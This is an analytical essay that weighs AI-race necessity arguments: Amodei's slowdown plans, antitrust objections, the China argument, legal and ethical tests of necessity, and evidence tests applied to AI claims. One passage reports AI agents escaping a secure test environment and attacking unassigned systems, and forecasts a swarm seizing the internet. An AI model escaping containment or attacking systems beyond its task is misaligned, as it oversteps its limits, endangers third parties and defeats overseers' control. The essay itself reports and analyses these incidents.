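Finally, Amodei wants China's cooperation while keeping chips from it. The Decoder described his June essay as "Cold War logic in AI clothing" because it treats cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies. His November plan keeps export controls in place, so the United States could not offer to relax them in exchange for a verified slowdown. Anthropic's two papers from early summer also treat the dangers separately. In May it described what would happen if China caught up. In June it called for the option to pause, in a paper that never uses the word "China", as Goldstein notes in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. He thinks a global pause is impossible without Beijing.

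Anthropic's reason for staying at the front of AI development is what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", in which rivals adopt its safety practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of these practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practices. He admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Zvi Mowshowitz replies that rivals copy Anthropic's speed as well as its precautions. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he considers those precautions "woefully inadequate", so he thinks they don't make up for the acceleration.

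### Who gains from a slowdown

The Chinese state newspaper Global Times accused the companies of wanting to preserve their market dominance. Its *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) points out that Amodei's essay appeared the day after reports that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion by selling shares to the public, at a valuation of about $2 trillion. Anthropic had also agreed to buy computing power, including more than $100 billion worth from Amazon over ten years. One Chinese analyst suggested that the company could present any weakness in revenue as responsible leadership. Another argued that testing and auditing rules would burden small competitors more than large ones.

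The timing is weak evidence of a commercial motive. A chief executive about to sell shares might want to advertise how powerful his product is, but he could also lower the share price by telling investors that similar products could wreck the internet and asking for a law to restrain his own. The argument about competition is stronger, because an equal slowdown would keep the leading company ahead. That would be true even if Amodei believed everything he said. The danger could also be real whether or not he believed in it.

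Dave Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but "not worried enough to delay going public", and objects to letting the leading company design its own supervision. He argues that evaluators paid well by Anthropic's backers would depend on the company, while evaluators who earned a fifth of what the people at the next desk earned would soon apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

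Amodei had already asked governments to require evaluators at other companies, and in November he proposed putting them into law, which answers part of this objection. He also took two positions that a company trying to shield itself would probably have avoided. According to Mowshowitz's quotations from the sequel, he wanted states to stay free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he wrote that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it caused. In 2025, OpenAI had asked for protection from state laws. But supporting a law that Congress may never pass requires little sacrifice, and Karpf's question about pay would remain even under a good law.

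### The antitrust dispute

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they offer, because customers then get less for their money. An agreement to develop AI more slowly could break that rule, so Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The waiver would be an exceptional measure in the strict sense, because it would suspend an ordinary rule in response to a danger.

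On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies that make these chatbots. *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Fortune, 2026) reported that the subscribers accuse the companies of making an illegal agreement, mostly on the day Amodei's essay appeared, and claim that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable. They also cited a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

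The plaintiffs object to a private agreement among the companies, but they accept that each company may slow down by itself and that all of them may ask Congress for rules or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if such agreements controlled its safety. He therefore accepts the danger Amodei describes but draws the opposite conclusion about who should manage it.

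To win, the plaintiffs have to show that the companies made an agreement. Several executives publicly praised the same essay on one day, but that is weaker evidence of an agreement than a shared schedule of release dates would be. Progress has not obviously slowed either, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the top score on a leading index by December. This weakens the argument that subscribers lost anything and supports the view that the companies' calls for a slowdown have changed little.

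Politicians and officials were hostile to an antitrust exemption. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety rules and an antitrust shield at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). In October the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). In September, however, Trump had asked why the companies wanted regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

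A better objection is that the companies may not need an antitrust exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors whether an agreement to slow down needs special protection or whether existing antitrust principles are enough. Altman also said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

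The legal risk depends on what the companies want to do. Sharing the results of a safety test probably carries little. Promising one another not to release a better model before June carries much more, and only that kind of promise would slow a race. But if Congress limited the pace, as Amodei proposed in November, the companies would not have to agree on a limit among themselves.

### The objection that slowing down helps China

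Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can win the AI race either by making the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first. He thinks Amodei's plan threatens both routes. Inspections, tests before release and the power to withdraw a faulty model all require someone to stay in control of the model, which is impossible once anyone can download the weights. Meanwhile, people downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months.

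Leavy is right that companies couldn't publish a model's weights if they were required to be able to withdraw it. Whether this would hand the market to China depends on which models the requirement covers. If it covered only the few most capable, American companies could still publish weaker ones to compete with Qwen. Downloads measure how widely people use a model, not how close its makers are to superintelligence.

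His argument about superintelligence is a necessity claim about a rival, so he would have to show how much of the lead a particular slowdown would lose. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei answers that the country has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. That is plausible for a few weeks of testing, but the extra year or two he hopes for would require either a much longer lead than the current one or China's agreement.

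### Whether the fear is sincere and whether it is justified

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years working on model training there and at OpenAI. He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before 2030, and that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) quotes him as saying "This is not a marketing stunt". Because he left just before Anthropic's share sale, he is a more credible witness than someone who stayed to sell shares. But he also said that neither company was acting responsibly, so his testimony is better evidence that executives sincerely fear AI than that they are acting responsibly.

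The companies have accepted some losses. Anthropic held back the release of Mythos Preview in April, and earlier in the year it lost its federal business rather than drop two restrictions on how the military could use Claude. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August. In late September, Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had again escaped from a secure test environment and that the company was pausing training a second time. A company that wanted only publicity would have avoided most of these losses, although companies also have ordinary business reasons not to release a hacking tool or let their agents attack strangers. However, Global Times cites The Wall Street Journal's observation that Anthropic had not slowed its own work when Amodei asked the industry to slow down. The one step Anthropic took alone, admitting evaluators, was a much smaller sacrifice than a delay.

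The incidents are stronger evidence of danger than the resignations, because sincere people can still be wrong. They show that current agents sometimes break out of their limits and attack systems nobody told them to attack, and that this can happen again after a company has tightened its security. Amodei's forecast that a swarm could seize the internet within a year goes beyond this evidence and depends on how fast hacking skills improve and how well defenders use the same tools.

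The evidence for recursive self-improvement is similar. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. It says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in a research project better than a person had, using another copy of Claude as the judge. At 129 moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn, its best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, Claude did better only about 20 per cent of the time. These results support the claim that AI speeds up AI research, but they suggest people are still better at deciding what to work on.

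The weakest premise is that a slowdown would let safety work catch up. Amodei doesn't estimate how much a year's delay would reduce the danger. He has a plausible use for the time, since researchers can now study models that deceive and cheat, but a slowdown that came too early would achieve less than he hopes.

People who fear AI can exaggerate the threat as easily as people who fear China. Goldstein writes that Claude could run its own operating code 52 times faster than eleven months earlier. The figure of 52 is Anthropic's measure of how much Claude could speed up a small training program it was given to improve, and the comparable figure a year before was about 3. Goldstein also predicts that AI will shorten the cycle of innovation "from months to literally seconds". Anthropic's report does not support this prediction, and says that even a self-improving system would have to wait for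 computing power.

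## What law and ethics demand of a plea of necessity

People who warn about China and people who warn about AI itself both argue that a danger permits something ordinarily forbidden. Governments have made this argument for centuries, and lawyers and philosophers have worked out what a government must prove before anyone should accept it.

The main legal rule is Article 25 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with comments* (2001). The commission is a group of legal experts that the United Nations set up to put international law into writing. Its articles apply only to states, and only when they break their international obligations, so a company that skips its own safety test, or a legislature that repeals its own AI law, usually needs no excuse under Article 25. The rules are still useful as standards of argument,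 because judges and diplomats developed them for similar disputes, in which a government says it had no choice and somebody else has to decide whether that is true.

### From the Caroline to Article 25

In December 1837, an American steamer, the Caroline, was carrying men and supplies to rebels against British rule in Canada who held an island in the Niagara River. British forces crossed into American territory and destroyed the ship. Britain said it had acted in self-defence. In 1841 Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". He also wanted proof that the raiders had done nothing excessive, since a raid justified by necessity could go no further than necessity required.

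In 1842 the two governments agreed on the principle but disagreed about whether the raid satisfied it. The British envoy, Lord Ashburton, accepted that a state could enter another's territory only "for the shortest possible period" and within the narrowest limits, but maintained that Britain had stayed within those limits. Lawyers still disagree about whether he was right. Craig Forcese's *The Merits of the Case* quotes a lawyer of the time who pointed out that the rebels had been firing on the British side day and night, and a later historian who thought the raid "hardly met the requirements" that Webster had set.

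Article 25 covers more than self-defence. A state may not plead necessity unless it meets all of these conditions:

- Its act was the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril.
- The act did not seriously harm an essential interest of the states to which it owed the obligation, or of the international community as a whole.
- The obligation itself does not rule out the plea.
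- The state did not contribute to the situation.

The peril has to be serious. In 1912 the Ottoman Empire argued that its finances had prevented it from paying a debt to Russia on time. The arbitrators accepted that a threat to a state's existence could excuse a delay, but called it a "manifest exaggeration" to say that paying about six million francs would have endangered the empire.

An alternative rules out the plea even if it costs more, is less convenient or requires help from other countries. In March 1967, the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and spilled oil that threatened the coast. Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil after other measures had failed, and no country protested. In 1914, by contrast, the German chancellor defended the invasion of neutral Belgium by telling parliament that necessity knows no law. Belgium had not threatened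 Germany, and the invasion harmed Belgium's most essential interest.

The condition about the obligation itself applies to rules that governments made for emergencies. The ICRC's *Necessity (as a defence)* explains that the laws of war allow no general plea of necessity because governments intended those laws to apply in emergencies. By the same reasoning, a company that wrote a safety rule with competition in mind could not fairly drop it because of competition, unless the rule allowed this.

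### Why Hungary lost its case

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia signed a treaty to build a joint system of dams and power plants on the Danube, at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. Hungary suspended work at Nagymaros in May 1989 and abandoned the dam there in October. It feared that the project would destroy wetlands and damage the wells that supplied two thirds of Budapest's water. When the dispute reached the International Court of Justice, Hungary pleaded a "state of ecological necessity".

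In its 1997 judgment, the court accepted that protecting the environment was an essential interest, so Hungary did not have to show that its existence as a state was at stake. But the court rejected the plea for three other reasons.

**The peril was too uncertain.** In June 1989 the Hungarian Academy of Sciences called the risk of building the system as planned unacceptable, but admitted it did not know enough to say the harm would occur. The judges held that even serious uncertainties could not by themselves establish a peril. They said a distant peril can count as imminent, but only if the evidence shows it is certain to arrive.

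Hungary also had other options. It could have regularly put gravel into the river below the dam to make up for erosion, and it could have purified river water for Budapest. These measures would have been more expensive, but the court held that the expense did not matter. The two governments were also still negotiating and might have agreed on changes to the project.

Finally, Hungary had helped to create the situation. It had signed the treaty after many scientific studies, and in February 1989 it had agreed to finish the work 15 months sooner. Three months later it suspended part of that work.

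The judges did not decide which side's scientists were right, because Hungary's plea failed either way. They also held that a state is not the sole judge of whether it has met the conditions. Even if the plea had succeeded, the treaty would have remained in force, and Hungary accepted that it would still owe compensation.

Herczegh (1997), a Hungarian member of the court, dissented in *Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project*. He found it surprising that the majority thought the risks were already known, though uncertain, when the treaty was signed. If Hungary learned of them only later, its signature is a weaker reason to blame it for the situation. But his objection does not explain why Hungary agreed to speed up the work in 1989, or why gravel and water treatment would not have been enough.

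### Walzer's supreme emergency

Philosophers have considered a harder case, in which a government wants to kill innocent people to prevent something worse. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer (1977) argues that armies may not deliberately attack civilians except in what he calls a supreme emergency, when the danger is both imminent and of an "unusual and horrifying kind". Neither an imminent but ordinary defeat nor a terrible but distant danger qualifies.

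The phrase comes from Winston Churchill, who used it early in the Second World War to argue for mining neutral Norway's waters to cut off Germany's supply of iron ore. Walzer rejects the argument because the Allied armies had not yet fought a battle and Britain was hoping for a quick victory, not trying to avoid defeat.

He thinks the real emergency lasted from the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942. Germany had defeated France and was advancing almost everywhere, and bombers were the only weapon with which Britain could strike Germany itself. The bombers were so inaccurate that they could hit a city but not reliably hit a factory. According to a 1941 study, about two thirds of the planes attacked their targets, and only a third of those dropped their bombs within five miles of their aiming point.

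Walzer concludes that if bombing German cities greatly improved the chance of defeating the Nazis, British leaders had to do it. But he insists that the people they killed kept their rights, and that the leaders were committing a crime even if they had no acceptable alternative. In July 1942 Churchill acknowledged that the Soviet and American war efforts had opened up other ways to win. Britain kept bombing cities until 1945. Most of the roughly 300,000 German victims died after the emergency had ended, and Walzer does not excuse those deaths. He says the scientists building the atomic bomb also faced a supreme emergency, until they learned how little progress Germany had made.

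Critics argue that the exception conflicts with Walzer's condemnation of terrorism. He defines terrorism as the random killing of civilians for a political purpose, which seems to cover the British raids he is prepared to accept. In *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, Lund (2011) reports that critics also find the exception inconsistent with Walzer's attacks on utilitarianism, the view that the best act is the one with the best overall consequences. Lund defends him, arguing that the exception is narrow and fits the value he places on political communities. Walzer admits that he may not be able to explain why a community may kill innocent people to survive when an individual may not.

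Philosophers disagree about how strict the rule against attacking civilians should be. Primoratz, in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, notes that some would never allow an army to break it. He considers Walzer's exception too permissive and would allow such attacks only to prevent what he calls a moral disaster.

Jeremy Waldron asks in *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* whether an enemy could make the same plea. If two countries each believe that the other is about to destroy it, each could claim permission to bomb the other's cities. Walzer can answer that the danger has to be real, but during a war usually no court can decide whether it is, so leaders judge their own case.

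It is also unclear whether the bombing met the condition that it would help avert the danger. Walzer supposes that Germany's defeat would have been much less likely without it, but he admits that he does not know the probabilities. Even a danger as terrible as Nazism could not justify killing civilians if their deaths did little to prevent it.

### Floyd's conditions for exceptional measures

Most exceptional measures do not involve bombing anyone. Rita Floyd, a scholar of international security, adapted the ethics of war to milder measures, such as surveillance or emergency laws. The theory of securitization describes how people come to accept such measures, while Floyd asks when a government would be right to use them. In *The Morality of Security* (2019), she argues that it may begin only if all of these are true:

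- A threat to survival objectively exists, whatever the government or the public believes.
- The thing under threat deserves protection because it meets basic human needs.
- The government sincerely intends to protect it and is not using the threat for some other purpose.
- The expected good is greater than the expected harm.
- The exceptional measures have a better chance of success than the alternatives.

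Under her other conditions, the government must direct the measures at the threat, do as little harm as possible, respect human rights, and end the measures once the threat is over.

People can disagree about whether a threat objectively exists, and officials have to decide before they know, as they did in 1942 about a German atomic bomb. Floyd's condition sets a standard for judging whether a claim is true but doesn't provide a way to find out. It still improves on asking only whether an audience was convinced.

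Floyd's condition about alternatives is easier to meet than the one in Article 25. Suppose a quarantine has a 70 per cent chance of stopping an epidemic and voluntary testing has a 60 per cent chance. A government that chose the quarantine could reasonably say it had picked the best option, but not that it had been forced to choose it, because the quarantine was not the only way to stop the epidemic.

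Article 25 has no equivalent to her demand for sincerity. That demand helps citizens decide whether to trust a government with exceptional powers, but not whether the government needs them.

### The conditions they share

The legal rules, Walzer's exception and Floyd's theory differ in detail, but together they suggest six conditions for a good plea of necessity:

1. **Real danger:** evidence shows that something essential is in serious danger.
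2. **Imminence:** the danger is close enough that waiting would make it much harder to prevent.
3. **No better alternative:** the proposed act would work, and nothing less harmful would, even at greater expense.
4. **Limited harm to others:** the act does not sacrifice other people's equally important interests.
5. **Clean hands:** whoever makes the plea did not do much to create the danger.
6. **Limits:** the act goes no further than the danger requires and stops when the danger ends.

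The clean-hands requirement comes mainly from Article 25, while the other conditions have support in both law and ethics. The court's rule that a state is not the sole judge of its own plea applies to all six conditions, because each is easier to meet if the party making the plea also decides whether it succeeds.

The four premises of the usual argument about a rival cover much of the first three conditions but leave out the remaining conditions. A government could prove all four premises and still have a bad plea because it endangered neutral countries, helped to start the race or had no plan to restore the safeguard afterwards.

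Harm to others matters especially when the risky move is skipping a safeguard. In ordinary self-defense, a country uses force against its attacker, but a company that releases an untested model to keep up with a rival endangers its own customers and people in countries outside the race. In this respect the company is more like Britain bombing German civilians than like a soldier shooting back, although it does not intend to harm anyone and the danger may be much smaller.

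### When the danger is slow and uncertain

A race seldom has a moment like the one Webster described, because a rival makes progress over months or years, and nobody knows exactly when it will become dangerous, or whether it will. Under the Danube judgment, a distant danger can support a plea of necessity only if it is certain. A state does not need perfect knowledge of the future, but the evidence available at the time must clearly establish the peril.

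The obvious reply is that once a danger is imminent, it may be too late to stop it. Walzer makes a similar complaint about Webster's test, which he thinks allows little more than a reflex, like throwing up one's arms before a blow. Hungary had an extreme version of this problem. Its Academy of Sciences said a reliable forecast would require at least five years of measurements after the Gabčíkovo works were complete, so Hungary could not get one before deciding whether to build them.

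This reply is right about the purpose of requiring imminence. A danger becomes urgent when the last chance to prevent it approaches, which may be long before the harm itself. Suppose a rival will finish a new weapon in 24 months and a defence takes 18 months to build. The defender can safely wait 6 months and learn more. If the weapon has only a 30 per cent chance of working, and tests during those 6 months will show whether it does, starting the defence now means a 70 per cent chance of taking its risks for nothing. But if the defence takes 30 months, the defender is already late and has to act on the evidence it has.

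Someone who says that waiting would be too late therefore has to estimate both how soon the danger will arrive and how long the response will take to work. The first estimate alone does not show that it is time to act. The condition about alternatives also applies, because a timely defence may be unnecessary if a safer one would also work in time.

If the reply excused governments from showing that the danger was real, it would permit far too much. Walzer describes how Britain and its allies went to war after a grandson of the French king Louis XIV inherited the Spanish throne in 1700, because they feared that France would dominate Europe. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel, whose theory permitted such wars, later admitted that the allies had been "too suspicious". Countries are always gaining and losing power, so a rule that allowed war whenever a rival grew stronger would allow it almost constantly.

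Walzer looks instead for a "sufficient threat", which requires a clear intention to do harm, active preparations that make this intention dangerous, and a situation in which waiting would greatly increase the risk. He thinks Israel faced such a threat in June 1967, when it attacked Egypt first. Egypt had massed troops near the border and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, and its president had said that if war came, the goal would be to destroy Israel. Walzer considers the attack legitimate even though Egypt probably did not intend to strike first. But he says the military preparations of an ordinary arms race do not count as a threat unless they break an agreed limit. By this standard, a rival's progress is not a sufficient threat without evidence of what the rival intends to do with it.

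An uncertain danger can still justify milder measures. In a later preface, Walzer argues that the embargo, weapons inspections and no-fly zones imposed on Iraq after 1991 needed less justification than the 2003 invasion because they did not carry the unpredictable consequences of a war. Similarly, in the Danube judgment, the court found that Hungary could have used its own dam to control at least part of the flow while it studied the project's effects. A government that fears waiting too long should therefore begin with reversible steps and require stronger evidence before taking irreversible ones, whether the warning is about a rival or about AI itself.

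### When the racers made the race

Without the clean-hands condition, a government could create a danger and then use it to justify breaking the rules. Walzer mentions a possible example. Churchill's government defended its bombing of German cities partly as a reprisal for German raids on London, but one scholar has argued that Churchill provoked those raids by bombing Berlin, to draw German aircraft away from British airfields.

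In a race, this can happen without any such plan. Suppose a company announces a crash programme in January, and a rival speeds up its own work in March. In June the first company says the rival's speed forces it to drop a safety test. The rival could make the same argument about the first company. If contributing to the danger rules out the plea, neither company can use it.

The Danube dispute took a similar course. After Hungary stopped work, Czechoslovakia built another dam on its own territory, and in October 1992 it diverted 80 to 90 per cent of the river's water into its canal. Czechoslovakia said Hungary's breach had made this inevitable. The court held that operating the diversion was unlawful too.

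Under Article 25, a state loses the plea only if it contributed substantially to the situation. A country that joined a race late and reluctantly therefore has a better plea than one that started it. The speaker's earlier conduct also counts, as Hungary's agreement to speed up the work did. A company that had lobbied against industry-wide speed limits would be in a poor position to say that their absence forced it to hurry.

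Applied strictly, however, the rule can give the wrong answer when the danger is real. A man who carelessly starts a fire may still break down his neighbour's door to rescue a child. If his carelessness made that impermissible, the child would suffer for his mistake. It makes more sense for him to break down the door and then pay for the damage to the door and from the fire. Similarly, the fact that a government helped to start a race does not prove that it would now be wrong to take a risk. But the government should bear more of the loss if the risk goes badly, and it cannot treat the rival's speed as beyond its influence. Before it claims that nothing less risky would work, it has to try slowing the race, for instance by offering to hold back if the rival verifiably does the same.

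## Evidence that can tell necessity from strategic framing

When a court considers a plea of necessity, both sides present evidence and the judges can take years to weigh it. Legislators, voters and company boards may have to decide within weeks, often with little more than a speaker's claim that a rival is about to win. They need to judge how far to trust that claim and what other evidence to ask for.

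### Why a warning alone proves little

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Under this rule, evidence supports a claim only if it is more likely to appear when the claim is true than when it is false.

Suppose an air force might ask for more missiles on 1,000 occasions, and the country really needs them to survive on 300 of those. The probability of real necessity is then 30 per cent before the air force says anything. The air force wants the missiles either way, so it claims necessity in 95 per cent of the real cases and 90 per cent of the others. That makes 285 true claims and 630 false ones, so someone who hears the claim should give it a probability of 285/915, or about 31 per cent. The claim raises the probability by only about one percentage point, even if the air force sincerely believes it.

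Repeating the claim adds little evidence. Even if five speakers with the same habits each reached it separately, hearing all five would raise the probability only to about 36 per cent. The air force's silence would be more informative than its warning. Because it stays silent in 15 real cases and 70 others, silence would lower the probability to about 18 per cent.

Now suppose the air force offers to give up its favourite bomber to pay for the missiles. It does this in 50 per cent of the real cases and only 10 per cent of the false ones. It therefore makes the offer in 150 real cases and 70 false ones, so the offer raises the probability that the danger is real to about 68 per cent. If the air force refuses to give up the bomber, the probability falls to about 19 per cent. All these percentages are invented, but they show why to look for behaviour that would be much less common if the danger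 were not real.

### Acts that cost the speaker something

In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling used game theory to explain how a state could make its threats believable. His answer was that a state could tie its own hands, leaving itself no easy way to back down (Reiter, 2025, *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*).

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon compared two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can tie their hands by making a public commitment that voters will punish them for breaking, or sink costs by paying at the start, for example by mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, because bluffing would leave them worse off. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this also makes war more likely. Fearon admitted that the logic that rules out bluffing in his model does not seem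 to hold in every real case.

One reason may be that many acts also benefit whoever performs them. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, notes that mobilising an army costs money whatever happens, but also makes victory more likely if war comes. In his model, leaders can bluff. Similarly, a company that spends $50 billion on data centres because it fears China also gets the data centres. The spending would be better evidence of that fear if the company gained nothing else from it.

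Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* describes two more kinds of signal. The sender incurs installment costs over time after sending the signal, and reducible costs at the start, though it can recover some of the latter. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds made a message more credible when the costs were high, and reducible costs did so even when they were low. CSET applies the four kinds to AI. For example, a company could incur an installment cost by accepting continuing checks on how it uses the chips in its data centres, or a reducible cost by investing in models whose workings people can interpret.

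AI companies have taken some costly steps that fit their warnings. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra told the Senate that in September 2025 the company stopped serving businesses with majority owners in China or other restricted regions, wherever those businesses are located. According to Chhabra (2025), no other frontier AI company had done this. The restriction fits Anthropic's warnings about China, but it may also have made Claude harder for competitors to copy, so its net cost is unclear.

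In November 2026 Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to work such as alignment, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. A company that only wanted to look careful could have chosen a step that disrupted its work less.

A speaker's sacrifice is evidence that it believes in a danger, but the belief may be wrong. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the danger is real, and a speaker makes the sacrifice 60 per cent of the time when it believes in the danger and 5 per cent of the time when it does not. A well-informed speaker believes in the danger in 80 per cent of cases where it is real and 10 per cent of cases where it is not, so its sacrifice raises the probability that the danger is real to about 67 per cent.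 A badly informed speaker also believes in the danger in 80 per cent of cases where it is real, but does so in 60 per cent of cases where it is not, so its sacrifice raises the probability to only about 36 per cent. The scientists who gave years of their lives to building the bomb before Hitler could were sincere, but they knew little about the German programme.

### Seven tests

The following tests cover both the danger and the risky move that the speaker wants to make.

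1. **Independent estimates.** The speaker passes if people with different interests and different data reach a similar figure. Someone who says that China is months behind in AI passes, because American, British and private researchers agree. Someone who says that China is ahead fails.
2. **The forecast record.** The speaker passes if their earlier predictions, with dates and probabilities, came closer to the truth than a simple rule such as "the gap will stay the same". One common score is the square of the error. A forecaster who gives a 90 per cent chance to something that doesn't happen scores 0.81, while one who gave it 60 per cent scores 0.36, and lower is better.
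3. **The same standard when it hurts.** The speaker passes by accepting the same reasoning when it leads somewhere inconvenient. A chip company that opposes safety tests because they shorten the American lead should also oppose its own sales to China if those would shorten it more.
4. **Cost in time.** The speaker passes by saying how long the safeguard takes and how long the lead is, and showing that the loss could realistically change who wins. Three weeks of testing against a 26-week lead uses about 12 per cent of it. Eight such tests, one after another, would use 24 of the 26 weeks, so the delays have to be added up.
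5. **Cheaper alternatives.** The speaker passes by having tried the less risky options, or by giving evidence that they would fail. A laboratory that wants to skip a test to stay ahead should already have protected its models against theft.
6. **A condition for stopping.** The speaker passes by naming in advance an observation that would end the need, and by letting someone else check it. For example, an air force could agree to cancel half its order if satellites found fewer than 50 enemy launchers by June.
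7. **An end date.** The speaker passes if the measure lapses unless someone renews it on new evidence. This protects the public when nobody manages to find out whether the stopping condition is true.

Independent estimates and the record of past forecasts are the best evidence of whether the danger is real. Keeping to the same standard mostly shows that the speaker is sincere. The last four tests are about whether the risky move is necessary, and it may not be even when the danger is real.

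*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, holds David Sacks to a single standard, since he opposed AI safety laws but also tried to loosen chip export controls. The post cites a projection that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 without smuggling, and 10 times as much with it. Large sales of advanced chips to China would cut the advantage to about twofold. The post itself estimates that safety laws would cut a tenfold advantage only to about 9.8-fold.

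Sacks would reply that sales keep China dependent on American chips, and others argue that a chip shortage makes Chinese researchers more efficient. The blog answers that, by the same logic, strict safety laws should make American researchers more efficient, and reports that people who use the argument about China reject it when it is applied to the United States. That inconsistency is a good reason to doubt the argument, but it does not show whether chip sales would slow Chinese chipmaking.

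### Four cases

An outside estimate relevant to the 2026 slowdown proposals comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. After examining Anthropic from the inside, METR found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (AP, 2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a wide uncertainty range for this estimate, roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

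The table applies the tests to that case and three others. The verdicts are judgements, and "opposition to AI safety laws" covers many speakers whose arguments differ.

| Test | Missile gap | Atomic bomb after late 1944 | Opposition to AI safety laws | 2026 slowdown proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent estimates | Fail: other services expected far fewer launchers | Fail: German papers showed no bomb was near | Partial: China is close behind, but not ahead | Partial: METR confirms faster progress, not an imminent loss of control |
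| Forecast record | Fail: the Air Force had overestimated Soviet bombers | Unclear: too few forecasts | Unclear: opponents seldom predict how much a law will slow anyone | Unclear: Amodei's main forecast falls due in 2027 |
| Same standard when it hurts | Fail: the Air Force read a pause in Soviet tests as a sign of success | Mostly fail: very few scientists left | Mixed: some opponents also want to sell chips to China | Partial: Anthropic delayed a model after a year of going faster |
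| Cost in time | Fail: better evidence was about a year away | Fail: Germany was not racing | Fail for most tests and disclosures; possible pass for a year-long licence | Partial: the cost is known, the gain in safety is not |
| Cheaper alternatives | Partial: spy planes and satellites were already in use | Fail for Germany; disputed for Japan | Mostly fail: few show that better security would not protect the lead | Partial: Anthropic backed milder laws before |
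| Condition for stopping | Fail: the build-up outlasted the claim | Fail: no agreed point at which to stop | Fail: no agreed lead that would be enough | Partial: proposed limits, but weak measures |
| End date | Fail | Fail | Mixed: a proposed ban on state laws had one, repeals do not | Mixed: Anthropic's delay has one, the proposed legal limits do not |

The historical cases are easy to judge in hindsight, and tests that only reject false claims would be of little use. The American bomb project in 1942 is a fairer case for checking the tests. It had no condition for stopping, but given the evidence at the time, it would have done much better on them than the missile build-up, even though the fear behind it was mistaken.

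Astral Codex Ten looked at AI safety laws that require the largest developers to publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and report the results. It estimated that the testing would cost about $25 million for a company whose next model might cost $25 billion or more to train, or about 0.1 per cent. People who worked at AI companies told the blogger that delay and complexity would raise the cost to about 1 per cent. He allowed another 1 per cent for laws that might follow.

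The blog equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. If equal percentage changes in computing power correspond to equal amounts of time, a 2 per cent loss means a delay of about three to six days. But the estimate is little more than an informed guess. If the true loss were 20 per cent, the delay would be one to two months, a large part of the United States' lead, which is three to eight months by most measurements.

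Opponents have a stronger case against a different kind of law, such as Colorado's AI Act, which requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI for decisions to check every year whether it discriminates. The blog acknowledges that such duties could discourage organisations from adopting AI, and it expects China to compete hardest on adoption.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week pause is 12 to 23 per cent of the lead over China and, if "a few months" means three, nearly half of a lead over an American rival. The pause is therefore a real sacrifice, at least if Anthropic could have started training in November.

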